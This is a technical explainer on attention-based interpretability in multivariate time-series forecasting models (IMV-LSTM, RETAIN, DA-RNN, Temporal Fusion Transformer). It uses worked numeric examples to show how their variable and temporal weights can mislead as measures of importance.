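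The simplest version of this step, in Guo and Lin's 2018 network, computes the time scores, means and variable scores as weighted sums, some passed through a hyperbolic tangent. For eight rows of ten units, this takes 277 parameters, compared with 3,840 in the smallest recurrent layer. However, the tangent keeps the variable scores between −1 and 1, so with eight variables no variable's weight can exceed 0.51 or fall below 0.02. The network therefore cannot put nearly all its weight on one variable, even when that would fit the data best. The 2019 version allows any feedforward network as $v$, which can remove the limit.

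Guo and Lin also built a variant, MV-Fusion, that uses the variable weights to average the hidden states into one vector and makes a single forecast from it. Averaging the variables' separate forecasts is easier to interpret, and it also gave a lower RMSE on all four of their datasets, by 1.7% on artificial data and 4.4% on Beijing pollution data.

### Training by expectation-maximization

Guo and colleagues train the network with expectation-maximization, a method for models with a hidden quantity, which here is the variable picked at random for each hour. The method alternates between estimating the hidden quantity with the current parameters and improving the parameters with that estimate.

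The estimate is a posterior, the probability of each variable once the true pollution value $y_m$ of training sequence $m$ is known:

$$q_m^n = \frac{w_{n,m}\,\mathcal N(y_m;\, \mu_{n,m}, \tau_{n,m}^2)}{\sum_k w_{k,m}\,\mathcal N(y_m;\, \mu_{k,m}, \tau_{k,m}^2)} .$$

Suppose the pollution in the example is 78 µg/m³. The pollution row's forecast missed by 28, the dew-point row's by 2 and the wind row's by 58. With standard deviations of 10, the bell curves have relative heights at 78 of $e^{-3.92} = 0.020$, $e^{-0.02} = 0.980$ and about $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.012, 0.294 and practically zero, and dividing by their sum gives posteriors of 0.04, 0.96 and 0.00. Dew point has the largest posterior, despite having half the weight of past pollution in the forecast, because its row's forecast was much closer to the actual value.

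The loss for the parameters $\Theta$ and the importance vector $I$ has three terms:

$$\mathcal L(\Theta, I) = -\sum_m \sum_n q_m^n \bigl[\,\log \mathcal N(y_m;\, \mu_{n,m}, \tau_{n,m}^2) + \log w_{n,m} + \log I_n \bigr].$$

The term with the bell curve rewards each row for forecasting well, mainly in the hours for which it has a high posterior. The term with $w_{n,m}$ moves the variable weights towards the posteriors. The term with $I_n$ fits one set of proportions to all sequences at once. For each batch of training data, the procedure computes the posteriors, keeps them fixed while gradient descent lowers the first two terms, and then solves the third directly. Setting its derivative to zero, with the entries of $I$ summing to one, gives

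$$I_n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M q_m^n .$$

A variable's importance is therefore its average posterior over the $M$ training sequences. If the example's dataset had a second hour, with the same three forecasts and weights but a true value of 52, the posteriors for that hour would be 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00. The importances over the two hours would be 0.51 for past pollution, 0.49 for dew point and nearly 0 for wind, while the average weights would still be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

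Guo and colleagues prove that the loss is never smaller than the mixture's negative log-likelihood, the usual measure of how badly a probability model fits. Deleting the loss's third term, $I$, from their procedure would leave every forecast unchanged, because the posterior formula does not contain $I$ and gradient descent on the network's parameters uses only the other two terms. The term therefore can't act as they describe, as a regulariser that encourages individual sequences to follow the global pattern. For it to do so, the formula for $q_m^n$ would need an extra factor $I_n$.

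The 2019 training is thus closer to the 2018 training than it looks. Guo and Lin minimised the mixture's negative log-likelihood directly, with all variances set to one, and averaged the posteriors after training. A gradient step with freshly computed posteriors goes in exactly the same direction as a gradient step on that likelihood, because

$$\nabla \log \sum_n w_n \mathcal N_n = \sum_n q^n \,\nabla \log (w_n \mathcal N_n).$$

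The main practical change is that the network can now learn the standard deviations, which strongly affect the posteriors. If the example's three standard deviations were 30 instead of 10, dew point's posterior would be 0.43 and past pollution's 0.55. With the variance fixed at one, the posteriors also depend on the target's unit. In µg/m³, with misses of 28 and 2, the variable with the smaller miss gets almost all of the posterior probability. Dividing the pollution by 100 first changes the misses to 0.28 and 0.02, and the posteriors become 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09, almost the same as the weights.

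### Why not average the raw weights?

Guo and colleagues give two reasons for not inferring variable importance from the attention weights. The weights belong to single sequences, whereas importance should describe the whole dataset. The solar-plant histograms were also hard to rank, and the weights over time for the plant-temperature series were no easier to read.

Averaging the weights over the dataset also gives a global number, so the first reason isn't decisive. The posterior differs mainly in using the observed value, which Guo and Lin argue corrects the weights. They call the weights "prior attention" and the posteriors "posterior attention". In their Beijing plots, the posteriors for dew point are higher than the weights, and those for rain move towards zero.

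But in a well-trained network, the correction should mostly cancel out over the dataset. If we add a constant to variable $n$'s score, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to that constant is $\sum_m (q_m^n - w_{n,m})$. The derivative is zero at the best value of the constant, so the average posterior equals the average weight there. In the two-hour example, training would keep raising dew point's score because its average posterior of 0.49 exceeds its average weight of 0.3. The two averages need not be exactly equal in IMV-LSTM, where all variables share the scoring function, and the limited scores of the 2018 network make a gap more likely. A large gap on the training data suggests that the weights have not settled or cannot adapt enough.

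### A target that is the sum of two inputs

A mixture assumes that one variable at a time accounts for the target, but many targets depend on the sum of several variables' effects. A simple example is $y = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Guo and colleagues do not discuss this case, so the analysis below is not theirs.

Fix both weights at ½, give both rows the same standard deviation $\tau$, and let each row see only its own input. Start with the means $\mu_1 = x_1$ and $\mu_2 = x_2$. The row for $x_1$ then misses by $y - x_1 = x_2$, and the row for $x_2$ misses by $x_1$, so the posterior for $x_1$ is

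$$q^1 = \frac{e^{-x_2^2/2\tau^2}}{e^{-x_1^2/2\tau^2} + e^{-x_2^2/2\tau^2}} .$$

The next training update sets $\mu_1$ to the average of $y$ for each value of $x_1$, weighted by this posterior:

$$\mu_1^{\text{new}}(x_1) = \frac{\mathbb E[q^1 y \mid x_1]}{\mathbb E[q^1 \mid x_1]} = x_1 + \frac{\mathbb E[q^1 x_2 \mid x_1]}{\mathbb E[q^1 \mid x_1]} = x_1 .$$

The last fraction is zero because $q^1$ depends on $x_2$ only through its square, so positive and negative values of $x_2$ cancel. The same holds for the other row. The means $x_1$ and $x_2$ are therefore a fixed point of training for any $\tau$.

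The forecast at this point is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, half the true sum. Its error is also $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, so its mean squared error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The mean squared error would be 2 for always forecasting zero, 1 for using $x_1$ alone, and 0 for an ordinary linear regression.

The architecture can produce the exact sum, using weights of ½ and means $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, but training on the likelihood moves the network away from this solution. With those means, both rows have errors of the same size, $|x_1 - x_2|$, so each posterior is ½. The next full update then moves $\mu_1$ to the plain average of $y$ given $x_1$, which is $x_1$ again. Each row has to forecast the whole target by itself, and averaging two such forecasts cannot add up their separate information.

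Learned weights help somewhat. The posterior above equals a softmax over the scores $x_1^2/2\tau^2$ and $x_2^2/2\tau^2$, each of which depends on one input, so learned weights can match it. Each further round of idealised updates sharpens the weights, and in the limit the network uses only the input farther from zero. The mean squared error at that limit is $1 - 2/\pi$, about 0.36. When both inputs are 1, both rows forecast 1, so any weighted average of them is also 1, while the true value is 2.

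Training on the squared error of the weighted mean would remove the problem, because it scores only the final forecast. It would also change what the weights mean. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with means $1.25x_1$ and $5x_2$ give the exact sum $x_1 + x_2$, and so does any other pair of positive weights that sum to one, with the means rescaled to match. The weights could therefore show almost any split between two inputs that matter equally. The posterior would not be meaningful either, because a squared-error loss does not train the standard deviations or require any row to forecast the target.

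On real data, the mixture should lose less accuracy when one variable is nearly enough to make the forecast by itself. For pollution one hour ahead, the latest reading is probably almost enough, so averaging loses little accuracy. The loss should be larger when several variables each add information, as when electricity demand rises with both cold weather and working hours. In tests on eight artificial systems, *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems* found that IMV-LSTM's mean squared error was comparable to that of a model with only a constant and linear terms. This seems to be evidence against a large loss, but only if the IMV-LSTM in the test used the mixture likelihood. When the noise variance rose above one, IMV-LSTM's error was about ten times higher than the other model's.

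### Which loss the public code uses

Guo and Lin offered their code on request, so many users start from someone else's version. *IMV LSTM FastAPI Streamlit Implementation*, a GitHub project, applies the network to the Beijing data with the same eight series and ten-hour window. According to its guide, users should evaluate a model once its "final MSE" is satisfactory. The guide doesn't mention a mixture likelihood or expectation-maximization. This suggests that the project trains on squared error but doesn't prove it, because a program can minimise a likelihood and still report MSE. The documentation of ai4water, a Python library with an IMV-LSTM class, lists an `interpret` method to call after training but doesn't give the class's loss.

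Reading the code is the reliable way to check whether an implementation uses the 2019 loss. A network trained on that loss outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each variable, and its training step uses the true value to compute the posteriors. A program that has one output per variable and passes the weighted mean to a squared-error function keeps the architecture of IMV-LSTM but drops its probability model. Its forecasts may well be as good or better, but its weights are ambiguous in the same way as the 0.8 and 0.2 above, and the 2019 formula for importance no longer applies.

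Papers also define the importance vector differently. *L-VISP* (2026), a tool for predicting cancer patients' symptoms, uses IMV-LSTM with nine symptoms and three types of treatment as inputs. It defines a variable's importance as the average of a "posterior probability" that a softmax layer computes from the row summaries. In the 2019 paper's terms, this is the average variable weight, since the layer is not given the outcome. If L-VISP's network used the mixture likelihood and trained well, the average weight would be close to the average posterior. Under another loss, only the average weight would exist.

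*L-VISP* also excludes the predicted symptom from the inputs, so that the symptom's own history does not dominate the ranking. This is sensible for studying how other symptoms relate to it, but the resulting importances describe a different forecasting task from one that includes that history.

### Which hours count for each variable

The attention over time gives a further set of numbers. Guo and colleagues define the temporal importance of hour $t$ for variable $n$ as the average attention weight over the training sequences:

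$$A_t^n = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^M \alpha_{t,m}^n .$$

For each variable, the entries sum to one across the hours. Expectation-maximization could also produce these numbers, but it would need a mixture over hours nested inside the mixture over variables. To save computing time, the 2019 paper averages the raw weights instead, although it avoids this kind of average for variables. The averages do not depend on the observed outcome.

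For Beijing, recent hours had the most weight in the snow and wind-speed rows, while the weight in the pollution row covered about five hours. At the solar plant, cloud cover mattered over roughly 13 of the 20 steps in the window. For indoor temperature, the weights were mostly uniform, which could mean that all ten steps mattered equally or that the attention had learned no preference.

The temporal weights are only a rough guide to which hours matter, for two reasons. The hidden state at hour eight already summarises hours one to eight, so a large weight on hour eight may reflect a reading from hour three that is still in the memory. The last hidden state also feeds directly into the forecast, alongside the context vector. In the 2018 network, attention covers only the earlier hours, so a ten-hour window has nine weights and none for the most recent hour. The forecast could depend entirely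 on the last state, and the temporal weights would still sum to one.

### What a user can say from each number

A variable weight of 0.3 for dew point means that the dew-point row's forecast received 30% of the weight in this hour's average. It does not mean that dew point caused 30% of the pollution, or that the forecast would change by 30% without it. In IMV-Full, the weight is an even less reliable measure of dew point's contribution, because the shared gates let other variables influence the dew-point row.

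The products $w_n \mu_n$ are in µg/m³ and sum to the forecast, but their signs do not show whether a variable raised or lowered it. In the first example the products are 30, 24 and 2. Wind's product is +2, but the wind row's forecast of 20 was lower than the others, so it pulled the average down. Without the wind row, and with the other two weights rescaled to sum to one, the forecast would be 60 instead of 56, so wind lowered it by 4 µg/m³. Someone who needs a signed contribution can compute this difference for each variable, though the differences will not generally sum to the forecast.

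The posterior for a single hour is available only after the true value arrives, so it can't explain a forecast when the service issues it. It shows which row's forecast fitted the outcome best, allowing for the row's weight and standard deviation. A variable that carries little information can get a misleadingly high posterior because its row has a large standard deviation. For example, the pollution row might forecast 90 with a standard deviation of 20 and a weight of 0.9, while the snow row, which has seen only zeros, forecasts the long-run average of 100 with a standard deviation of 90 and a weight of 0.1. If pollution then jumps to 190, the snow row's posterior exceeds 0.999 even though snow had nothing to do with the jump, because only its wide bell curve gives 190 more than a negligible density. Averaged over a dataset, such hours give snow an importance that reflects how often pollution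 falls far from the other rows' forecasts.

An importance of 0.4 therefore means that a variable's row had an average posterior of 0.4 on the training data. It has no sign, and it depends on which other variables are in the network. It can also be very counterintuitive. For Beijing, Guo and Lin (2018) report 0.38 for dew point and 0.35 for wind speed, but only 0.05 for past pollution and 0.04 each for snow and rain. It is hard to believe that an accurate one-hour forecast depends so little on the latest pollution reading. A likely explanation is that the network's shared gates carried pollution information into the dew-point and wind rows.

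A year later, using a ten-hour window instead of a 30-hour one, Guo and colleagues ranked wind speed, pressure, snow and rain highly. Snow and rain had moved from the bottom to near the top, although the data came from the same city and the same years. Both papers cite the same study of Beijing's air to support their rankings. Someone choosing which instruments to keep should at least train the network several times, with more than one window length, and rely only on the parts of the ranking that recur.

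## Weighting the input variables around a shared recurrent layer

IMV-LSTM needs a separate memory for each variable because it weights the variables only after the recurrent layer has read the whole window. Another option is to weight the inputs and keep an ordinary recurrent layer, whose memory mixes all variables. The network can then pick up interactions at every hour, such as the combined effect of damp and still air. But later layers transform the weighted inputs together, so the meaning of a weight depends on where in the network the variables mix.

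### RETAIN: recurrent networks that only produce weights

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) predicts heart failure from the records of a US health system, which represent each doctor's visit by a few codes out of 615 groups of diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Ordinary attention weights the hidden states of a recurrent network. RETAIN instead uses two recurrent networks only to produce weights, and applies these weights to the inputs after a single linear step.

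For the Beijing task, with hours in place of visits, the calculation is

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_t &= E x_t \\
(h_T^\alpha,\dots,h_1^\alpha) &= \mathrm{RNN}_\alpha(v_T,\dots,v_1), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(p^\top h_t^\alpha + b_\alpha)}{\sum_k \exp(p^\top h_k^\alpha + b_\alpha)}\\
(h_T^\beta,\dots,h_1^\beta) &= \mathrm{RNN}_\beta(v_T,\dots,v_1), \qquad \beta_t = \tanh(W_\beta h_t^\beta + b_\beta)\\
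\hat y_{T+1} &= b + u^\top \sum_t \alpha_t\, (\beta_t \odot v_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrix $E$ turns the eight readings of an hour into an embedding $v_t$, a vector with $m$ entries. The weight $\alpha_t$ is one number per hour, while $\beta_t$ has $m$ entries between −1 and 1, one for each entry of the embedding. Choi and colleagues call $\beta_t$ the variable-level attention, but each entry of the embedding combines all eight variables, so $\beta_t$ alone doesn't show how much wind contributed.

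Both recurrent networks read the window backwards, from the newest hour to the oldest. Choi and colleagues compare this to a doctor who starts with the latest visit. The order also matters in practice, because a network that read forwards would give the first visit the same score and the same $\beta$ at every later prediction, whatever had happened since.

The last line of the formulas gives a forecast in µg/m³. The heart failure model instead passes the sum through a logistic function to get a probability. Choi and colleagues note that squared error can replace their classification loss when the target is a real number.

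### RETAIN's contribution formula

Let $E_n$ be the column of $E$ that belongs to variable $n$. The embedding is then a sum over variables, $v_t = \sum_n x_t^n E_n$. Putting this into the forecast and reordering the terms gives

$$
\hat y_{T+1} = b + \sum_t \sum_n \omega_t^n, \qquad
\omega_t^n = \underbrace{\alpha_t\, u^\top(\beta_t \odot E_n)}_{\kappa_t^n}\; x_t^n .
$$

The signed contribution $\omega_t^n$ is a coefficient $\kappa_t^n$ times the reading. The eighty contributions and the constant $b$ add up exactly to the forecast, and summing a variable's contributions over the ten hours gives its total contribution. In the heart failure model, the contributions and $b$ add up to the log-odds, so each contribution is measured in log-odds rather than percentage points of risk.

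The formula looks like a linear regression, except that its coefficients vary. Recurrent networks that read all the variables compute $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, so the coefficient of pollution can change with the wind. Suppose the embedding has two entries, with $E_{\text{pollution}} = (1, 0)$ and $E_{\text{wind}} = (0, 1)$, and the output weights are $u = (30, 20)$. In the latest hour, pollution and wind are 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations above their means. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is (0.8, −0.6), pollution contributes 0.5 × 30 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 12 µg/m³ and wind contributes 0.5 × 20 × (−0.6) × 0.5 = −3 µg/m³.

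Now suppose the wind rises to 1.5 and the first entry of $\beta$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in response, because the network has learned that strong wind carries old pollution away. Wind's contribution is now −9, and pollution's is 6, although the pollution reading has not changed. The forecast has fallen by 12 µg/m³, entirely because of the wind, but the formula attributes only 6 of the 12 to wind and the rest to pollution.

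The derivative of the forecast shows what the formula leaves out:

$$
\frac{\partial \hat y_{T+1}}{\partial x_t^n} = \kappa_t^n + \sum_s \sum_k x_s^k\, \frac{\partial \kappa_s^k}{\partial x_t^n} .
$$

The first term is the direct effect of a reading through its own coefficient. The double sum is the reading's effect on the coefficients of all variables at all hours. Because the networks run backwards, a reading at hour $t$ affects $\beta$ at that hour and at earlier ones, and through the softmax it affects $\alpha$ at every hour. Choi and colleagues derive their formula by holding $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, which drops the double sum. A variable exactly at its mean therefore gets a contribution of zero, even if its reading strongly affected the weights.

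The case study by Choi and colleagues contains an example of this. One patient had skin complaints at first and later a heart rhythm disorder and valve disease, and the model predicted a 24.7% risk of heart failure. When the researchers added two drugs for the rhythm disorder to the record, the predicted risk fell to 21.7%. The drugs' contributions were negative, but the positive contributions of the rhythm disorder and the valve disease at the last visit also shrank, so part of the drugs' effect was attributed to the two diseases. Feeding the model the original visits in reverse order lowered the predicted risk to 9.0%. The sum doesn't depend on order, so that whole drop came from the weights.

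RETAIN's contributions correctly break down a single forecast, which IMV-LSTM's weights do not. However, RETAIN's contributions do not show how the forecast would change if a variable changed, and a resident who is told that wind lowered today's forecast by 3 µg/m³ will probably think the figure does show this.

### The dual-stage attention network

RETAIN's inputs reach the forecast through a sum, whereas those of the dual-stage attention-based recurrent neural network (DA-RNN) first pass through two LSTMs. Qin, Song and colleagues designed DA-RNN for tasks with many exogenous series, such as forecasting the NASDAQ 100 index from 81 share prices (*A Dual-Stage Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Time Series Prediction*, 2017). Guo and colleagues list it as DUAL in their comparisons.

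The first stage weights the exogenous variables at every hour. Let $X^n = (x_1^n, \dots, x_T^n)$ be the whole window of series $n$, and let $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$ be the hidden state and memory cell of the first LSTM, the encoder, after the previous hour. Then

$$
e_t^n = v^\top \tanh\bigl(W[h_{t-1}; c_{t-1}] + U X^n\bigr), \qquad
a_t^n = \frac{\exp e_t^n}{\sum_k \exp e_t^k}, \qquad
\tilde x_t^n = a_t^n x_t^n .
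$$

The encoder receives the scaled readings $\tilde x_t$ instead of $x_t$ and otherwise runs as an ordinary LSTM. Qin and colleagues interpret $a_t^n$ as the importance of series $n$ at hour $t$. A ten-hour window with seven weather series has seventy of these weights.

The variables mix as soon as the encoder multiplies $\tilde x_t$ by its weight matrices. Each unit of the candidate sums the terms $W_z^n a_t^n x_t^n$, so a variable's effect depends on the product of its attention weight and its matrix entry. Suppose dew point has an attention weight of 0.8 and a matrix entry of 0.5, wind has an attention weight of 0.2 and a matrix entry of −4, and both readings are 1. Dew point adds 0.4 and wind adds −0.8, so wind's effect is twice as large and opposite in sign, with a quarter of the attention weight. Training does not favour small matrix entries for variables with small attention weights.

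The parameters $v$, $W$ and $U$ carry no index $n$, so all series share one scoring function, which tells them apart only by their values. Qin and colleagues do not discuss this consequence of the formula. If standardised wind and temperature followed the same curve over ten hours, they would get the same weights. The network can therefore learn to give more weight to series with a certain shape, but it cannot learn that wind matters more than temperature in general. The score also uses the whole window, so the weight for hour three depends in part on the values in hours four to ten.

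Qin and colleagues tested their attention weights by adding 81 randomly permuted copies of the share prices to the inputs, and the copies received smaller weights than the originals. If the permutation shuffled the order of the minutes, the copies jumped about while the real prices moved smoothly, and a scoring function that responds to a series' shape could tell them apart without any information on which series help the forecast. With the copies added, the RMSE of the 128-unit network also rose from 0.33 to 0.42, which Qin and colleagues call comparable.

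The second stage is attention over time. At each of its steps, a second LSTM, the decoder, weights the encoder's ten hidden states with a softmax and combines them into a context vector, as in the translation models. It then adds a multiple of the last target value to a weighted sum of the context vector's entries and updates its state with the resulting number. The target's history therefore enters the network only in the decoder, after the input attention.

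As a result, past pollution never gets a variable weight. In Beijing, the seven weather weights would sum to one at every hour even if the forecast depended almost entirely on the last pollution reading. A weight of 0.5 for wind could mean at most half of the weather's influence, so it is not comparable to a weight from IMV-LSTM, where past pollution gets part of the total weight.

Qin and colleagues also define the task differently from most forecasters. Their network estimates $y_T$ from the target up to step $T-1$ and the exogenous series up to step $T$. For the stock index, the inputs include share prices from the same minute. A service forecasting pollution has no weather readings for the coming hour, so it would have to shift the exogenous series back by one step.

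### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) forecasts many steps at once and handles inputs of different types. Lim, Arık and colleagues presented it in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, a 2019 preprint that was published in a journal in 2021. Jochum, Kouroudis and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated surrogate dynamics for dynamical, stochastic system evolution*, use it in place of slow physical simulations and interpret its weights as the relative importance of the simulation's parameters.

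The TFT sorts inputs by when their values are known. Static inputs, such as a shop's number, never change. Past inputs cover the look-back window and include the target. Future inputs, such as the hour of the day or a public holiday, are known in advance. In a forecast of Beijing's pollution for the next 24 hours, pollution and weather would be past inputs only, while the hour and the month would be both past and future inputs.

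Most of the network consists of one building block, the gated residual network. It takes a vector $a$ and, optionally, a context vector $c$ that carries static information:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\eta_2 &= \mathrm{ELU}(W_2 a + W_3 c + b_2)\\
\eta_1 &= W_1 \eta_2 + b_1\\
\mathrm{GLU}(\eta_1) &= \sigma(W_4 \eta_1 + b_4) \odot (W_5 \eta_1 + b_5)\\
\mathrm{GRN}(a, c) &= \mathrm{LayerNorm}\bigl(a + \mathrm{GLU}(\eta_1)\bigr)
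\end{aligned}
$$

ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces a negative number $z$ with $e^z - 1$, which never falls below −1. The first two lines compute a nonlinear correction to $a$. The third line multiplies the correction by a gate between 0 and 1, and the fourth adds it to the original vector. If the input to the gate's logistic function is −5, the gate is 0.007 and the block passes on $a$ almost unchanged. The network can therefore switch off processing that the data do not support, which Lim and colleagues expected to help on small or noisy datasets. LayerNorm shifts and rescales the entries of the sum to a common mean and spread.

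Variable selection uses this block twice. The network first turns each variable $n$ at hour $t$ into a vector $\xi_t^n$, and $\Xi_t$ is all of these vectors end to end. Then

$$
w_t = \mathrm{Softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{GRN}_w(\Xi_t, c_s)\bigr), \qquad
\tilde\xi_t^n = \mathrm{GRN}_n(\xi_t^n), \qquad
\tilde\xi_t = \sum_n w_t^n\, \tilde\xi_t^n ,
$$

where $c_s$ is a context vector computed from the static inputs. One gated block produces the selection weights from all variables of the hour. Another block, separate for each variable, processes that variable's vector alone. The variables mix in the sum on the right, before any recurrent layer, and the rest of the network works with one vector per hour.

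The TFT has two advantages over the dual-stage network for a reader of its weights. Its selection network has separate inputs for each variable, so it can learn that one variable matters more than another regardless of the shape of their curves. And because LayerNorm gives the processed vectors similar lengths, a variable with a large weight more often contributes a large share of the sum. But the weights at hour $t$ depend only on that hour's readings and the static inputs, so they cannot reflect, for example, that wind matters more after several damp hours.

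Static, past and future inputs each have their own selection network. Vectors computed from the static inputs set the initial memory of an LSTM encoder, which reads the weighted sums of the past inputs. An LSTM decoder starts from the encoder's final state and reads the weighted sums of the future inputs. The outputs of both LSTMs are combined with static information again and go into an attention layer, which computes a weighted sum over all earlier positions for each future step.

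Attention layers of this kind usually have several heads, which are parallel copies with their own weights. In the standard design each head also transforms the content differently before weighting it, so averaging the heads' attention weights makes little sense. Lim and colleagues give all heads the same transformation of the content and average only the weights:

$$
\tilde A(Q, K) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q W_Q^{(h)} \bigl(K W_K^{(h)}\bigr)^{\!\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right).
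$$

Here both $Q$ and $K$ contain the vectors of all time positions, $W_Q^{(h)}$ and $W_K^{(h)}$ are the matrices of head $h$, and $d$ is the length of the transformed vectors. Row $\tau$ of $\tilde A$ holds the weights for the forecast $\tau$ steps ahead. The final layers turn the result into forecasts of the target's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each step.

The attention weights peaked at daily intervals for electricity use and road traffic, and at weekly intervals for grocery sales. For the S&P 500's volatility they were nearly uniform on average, but Lim and colleagues measured how much each day's pattern differed from the average and found the largest differences around turbulent periods such as the 2008 financial crisis. Like IMV-LSTM's temporal weights, these weights show only roughly which hours matter, partly because a gated connection from the LSTM to the output bypasses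 the attention layer.

### A high weight with almost no contribution

A selection weight sets how much of a variable's vector goes into a sum, but later layers may ignore most of that vector. Suppose a model has two input variables for one hour, pollution and snow, and the layers after the selection forecast 60 µg/m³ plus 100 times the first entry of the sum. The processed vectors, both of length 1, are (0.6, 0.8) for pollution and (0.01, 1.00) for snow, and the selection weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

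The first entry of the sum is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.128, and the forecast is 72.8 µg/m³. Pollution contributes 12 µg/m³ with a weight of 0.2, while snow contributes only 0.8 µg/m³ with a weight of 0.8, because nearly all of snow's vector lies in the second entry, which the later layers do not use. If the pollution vector changes to (−0.6, 0.8), the forecast drops to 48.8 µg/m³. If the snow vector changes to (0.01, −1.00) and the weights stay the same, the forecast does not change.

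Training can lead the network to put weight on a variable that has no effect on the forecast. The softmax weights always sum to one, so the network can reduce the influence of pollution in an hour only by moving weight elsewhere. If it moves the weight to a variable whose vector doesn't affect the forecast, it adds no other influence. In the Beijing data, the cumulated hours of snow could be such a variable.

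The weights also depend on the readings. Suppose that snowfall changes both selection weights to 0.5. The forecast becomes 60 + 100 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 90.5 µg/m³, which is 17.7 higher than before, although the first entry of the snow vector is the same. Snow now has a large effect on the forecast because it changes the weight on pollution, but this effect doesn't show in snow's own weight, which fell, or in its term in the sum, which is 0.5 µg/m³. RETAIN's formula leaves out the same indirect effect.

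### Summarising the weights over a dataset

A TFT computes a new set of selection weights for every hour of every window. To describe a whole dataset, Lim and colleagues collect a variable's weights over the test set and report their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. They do this separately for each type of input. For the grocery chain Favorita, where the network forecast 30 days of sales for each product and shop from the previous 90 days, these were the median weights of the main variables:

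| Variable | Among past inputs | Among future inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sales (the target, as a logarithm) | 0.324 | not available |
| National holiday | 0.138 | 0.220 |
| Month | 0.122 | 0.155 |
| Day of the month | 0.089 | 0.116 |
| On promotion | 0.075 | 0.170 |
| Local holiday | 0.068 | 0.151 |
| Day of the week | 0.007 | 0.065 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a small set of sensible inputs. Most of the table fits this, but the day of the week has almost the lowest weights, even though grocery sales depend heavily on it. The attention layer probably explains this. Attention peaked at weekly intervals on this dataset, so the network could learn the weekly cycle from sales seven days earlier. A low selection weight thus means only that the network took little of the information from that variable, not that the information is unimportant.

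A user can tell from the percentiles whether the weights can explain individual forecasts. In the traffic data, the hour of the day had a weight of 0.781 among the future inputs at all three percentiles. A weight that is the same for practically every forecast describes the model in general but can't explain why today's forecast differs from yesterday's. In the volatility data, the month had a median weight of 0.055 among the future inputs and a 90th percentile of 0.713. A ranking by medians would place it near the bottom, although it received most of the weight in at least a tenth of the cases. The variation seems to help forecasting somewhat, since replacing the changing weights with trained constants raised the error at the 90th percentile by 4.1% on average.

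When a set contains only one variable, its weight is uninformative, because a softmax over one score always gives 1. The electricity, traffic and volatility datasets each have one static input, so its weight is always 1.000.

### Why the past and future weights cannot simply be added

The weights for past inputs and the weights for future inputs come from separate softmaxes, so each set sums to one even if its inputs have almost no effect on the forecast. Adding or averaging a variable's past and future weights can therefore give a misleading overall ranking.

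Combining the two sets of weights requires the share $s$ of the forecast that depends on the past inputs. With the table's figures, sales would have a combined weight of $0.324s$, and national holidays $0.138s + 0.220(1-s)$. Sales rank above holidays only if $s$ is above 0.54. Taking the mean of the two sets is equivalent to setting $s = 0.5$, which ranks holidays (0.179) above sales (0.162). The network never computes $s$, and there may be no single share, because past and future information are combined in the nonlinear LSTM decoder and again in the nonlinear attention layer.

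Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, describe the relationship between the two sets of weights, one for each type of input, as unclear. On artificial data with known importances, they found that no linear combination of the two sets resembled the true values. The safest option is to publish the two sets separately.

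### Correlated inputs and OmniTFT

The weights within one set add up to a fixed total, but correlated inputs can divide it arbitrarily. Rasiya Koya and Roy (2025), in *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation*, trained TFTs to simulate river flow in 531 US catchments. They supplied rainfall, solar radiation, temperatures and vapour pressure from three data products (Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS), so the network received three estimates of the same rainfall. Rainfall had the highest weights, which makes sense, and Daymet's rainfall ranked above the other two. Rasiya Koya and Roy take this as a sign that Daymet may be more reliable.

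This may be right, but the weights are weak evidence for it. A network can rely on any one of three nearly identical inputs, as IMV-LSTM's ranking of 21st Century Fox's two share classes showed. Comparing the forecast errors of networks that each receive only one product would be a better test. Adding the three rainfall weights is a reasonable way to rank rainfall against radiation, since they come from the same softmax.

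Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *OmniTFT*, changed the training of variable selection with correlated inputs in mind. Their network forecasts vital signs and laboratory results in intensive care, with 172 laboratory results among its inputs. They argue that many collinear inputs spread the selection weight thinly and confuse the attention layer. Their remedy is to add up the weights by group and penalise an even spread between groups. With $w_t$ for the past selection weights at time $t$ and $\mathcal G_g$ for the variables in group $g$,

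$$
p_g(t) = \frac{\sum_{n \in \mathcal G_g} w_t^n}{\sum_n w_t^n}, \qquad
H(p(t)) = -\sum_{g=1}^{3} p_g(t) \log p_g(t) .
$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when the three groups have equal shares and zero when one group has all the weight. Shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09, and shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.64. The training loss includes 0.01 times the average entropy over time, for the past and future weights together. Training therefore pushes the network to concentrate its weight on one group at each time step.

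However, Xu and colleagues group the inputs by three fixed types, which they call unknown, known and observed, rather than by correlation. Moving weight between two nearly identical laboratory tests in the same group does not change the penalty, so the penalty does not prevent the arbitrary division of weight that made Daymet's lead hard to interpret. The penalty also has no effect on the future inputs. They all belong to the known group, so that group's share is always one and the entropy is always zero.

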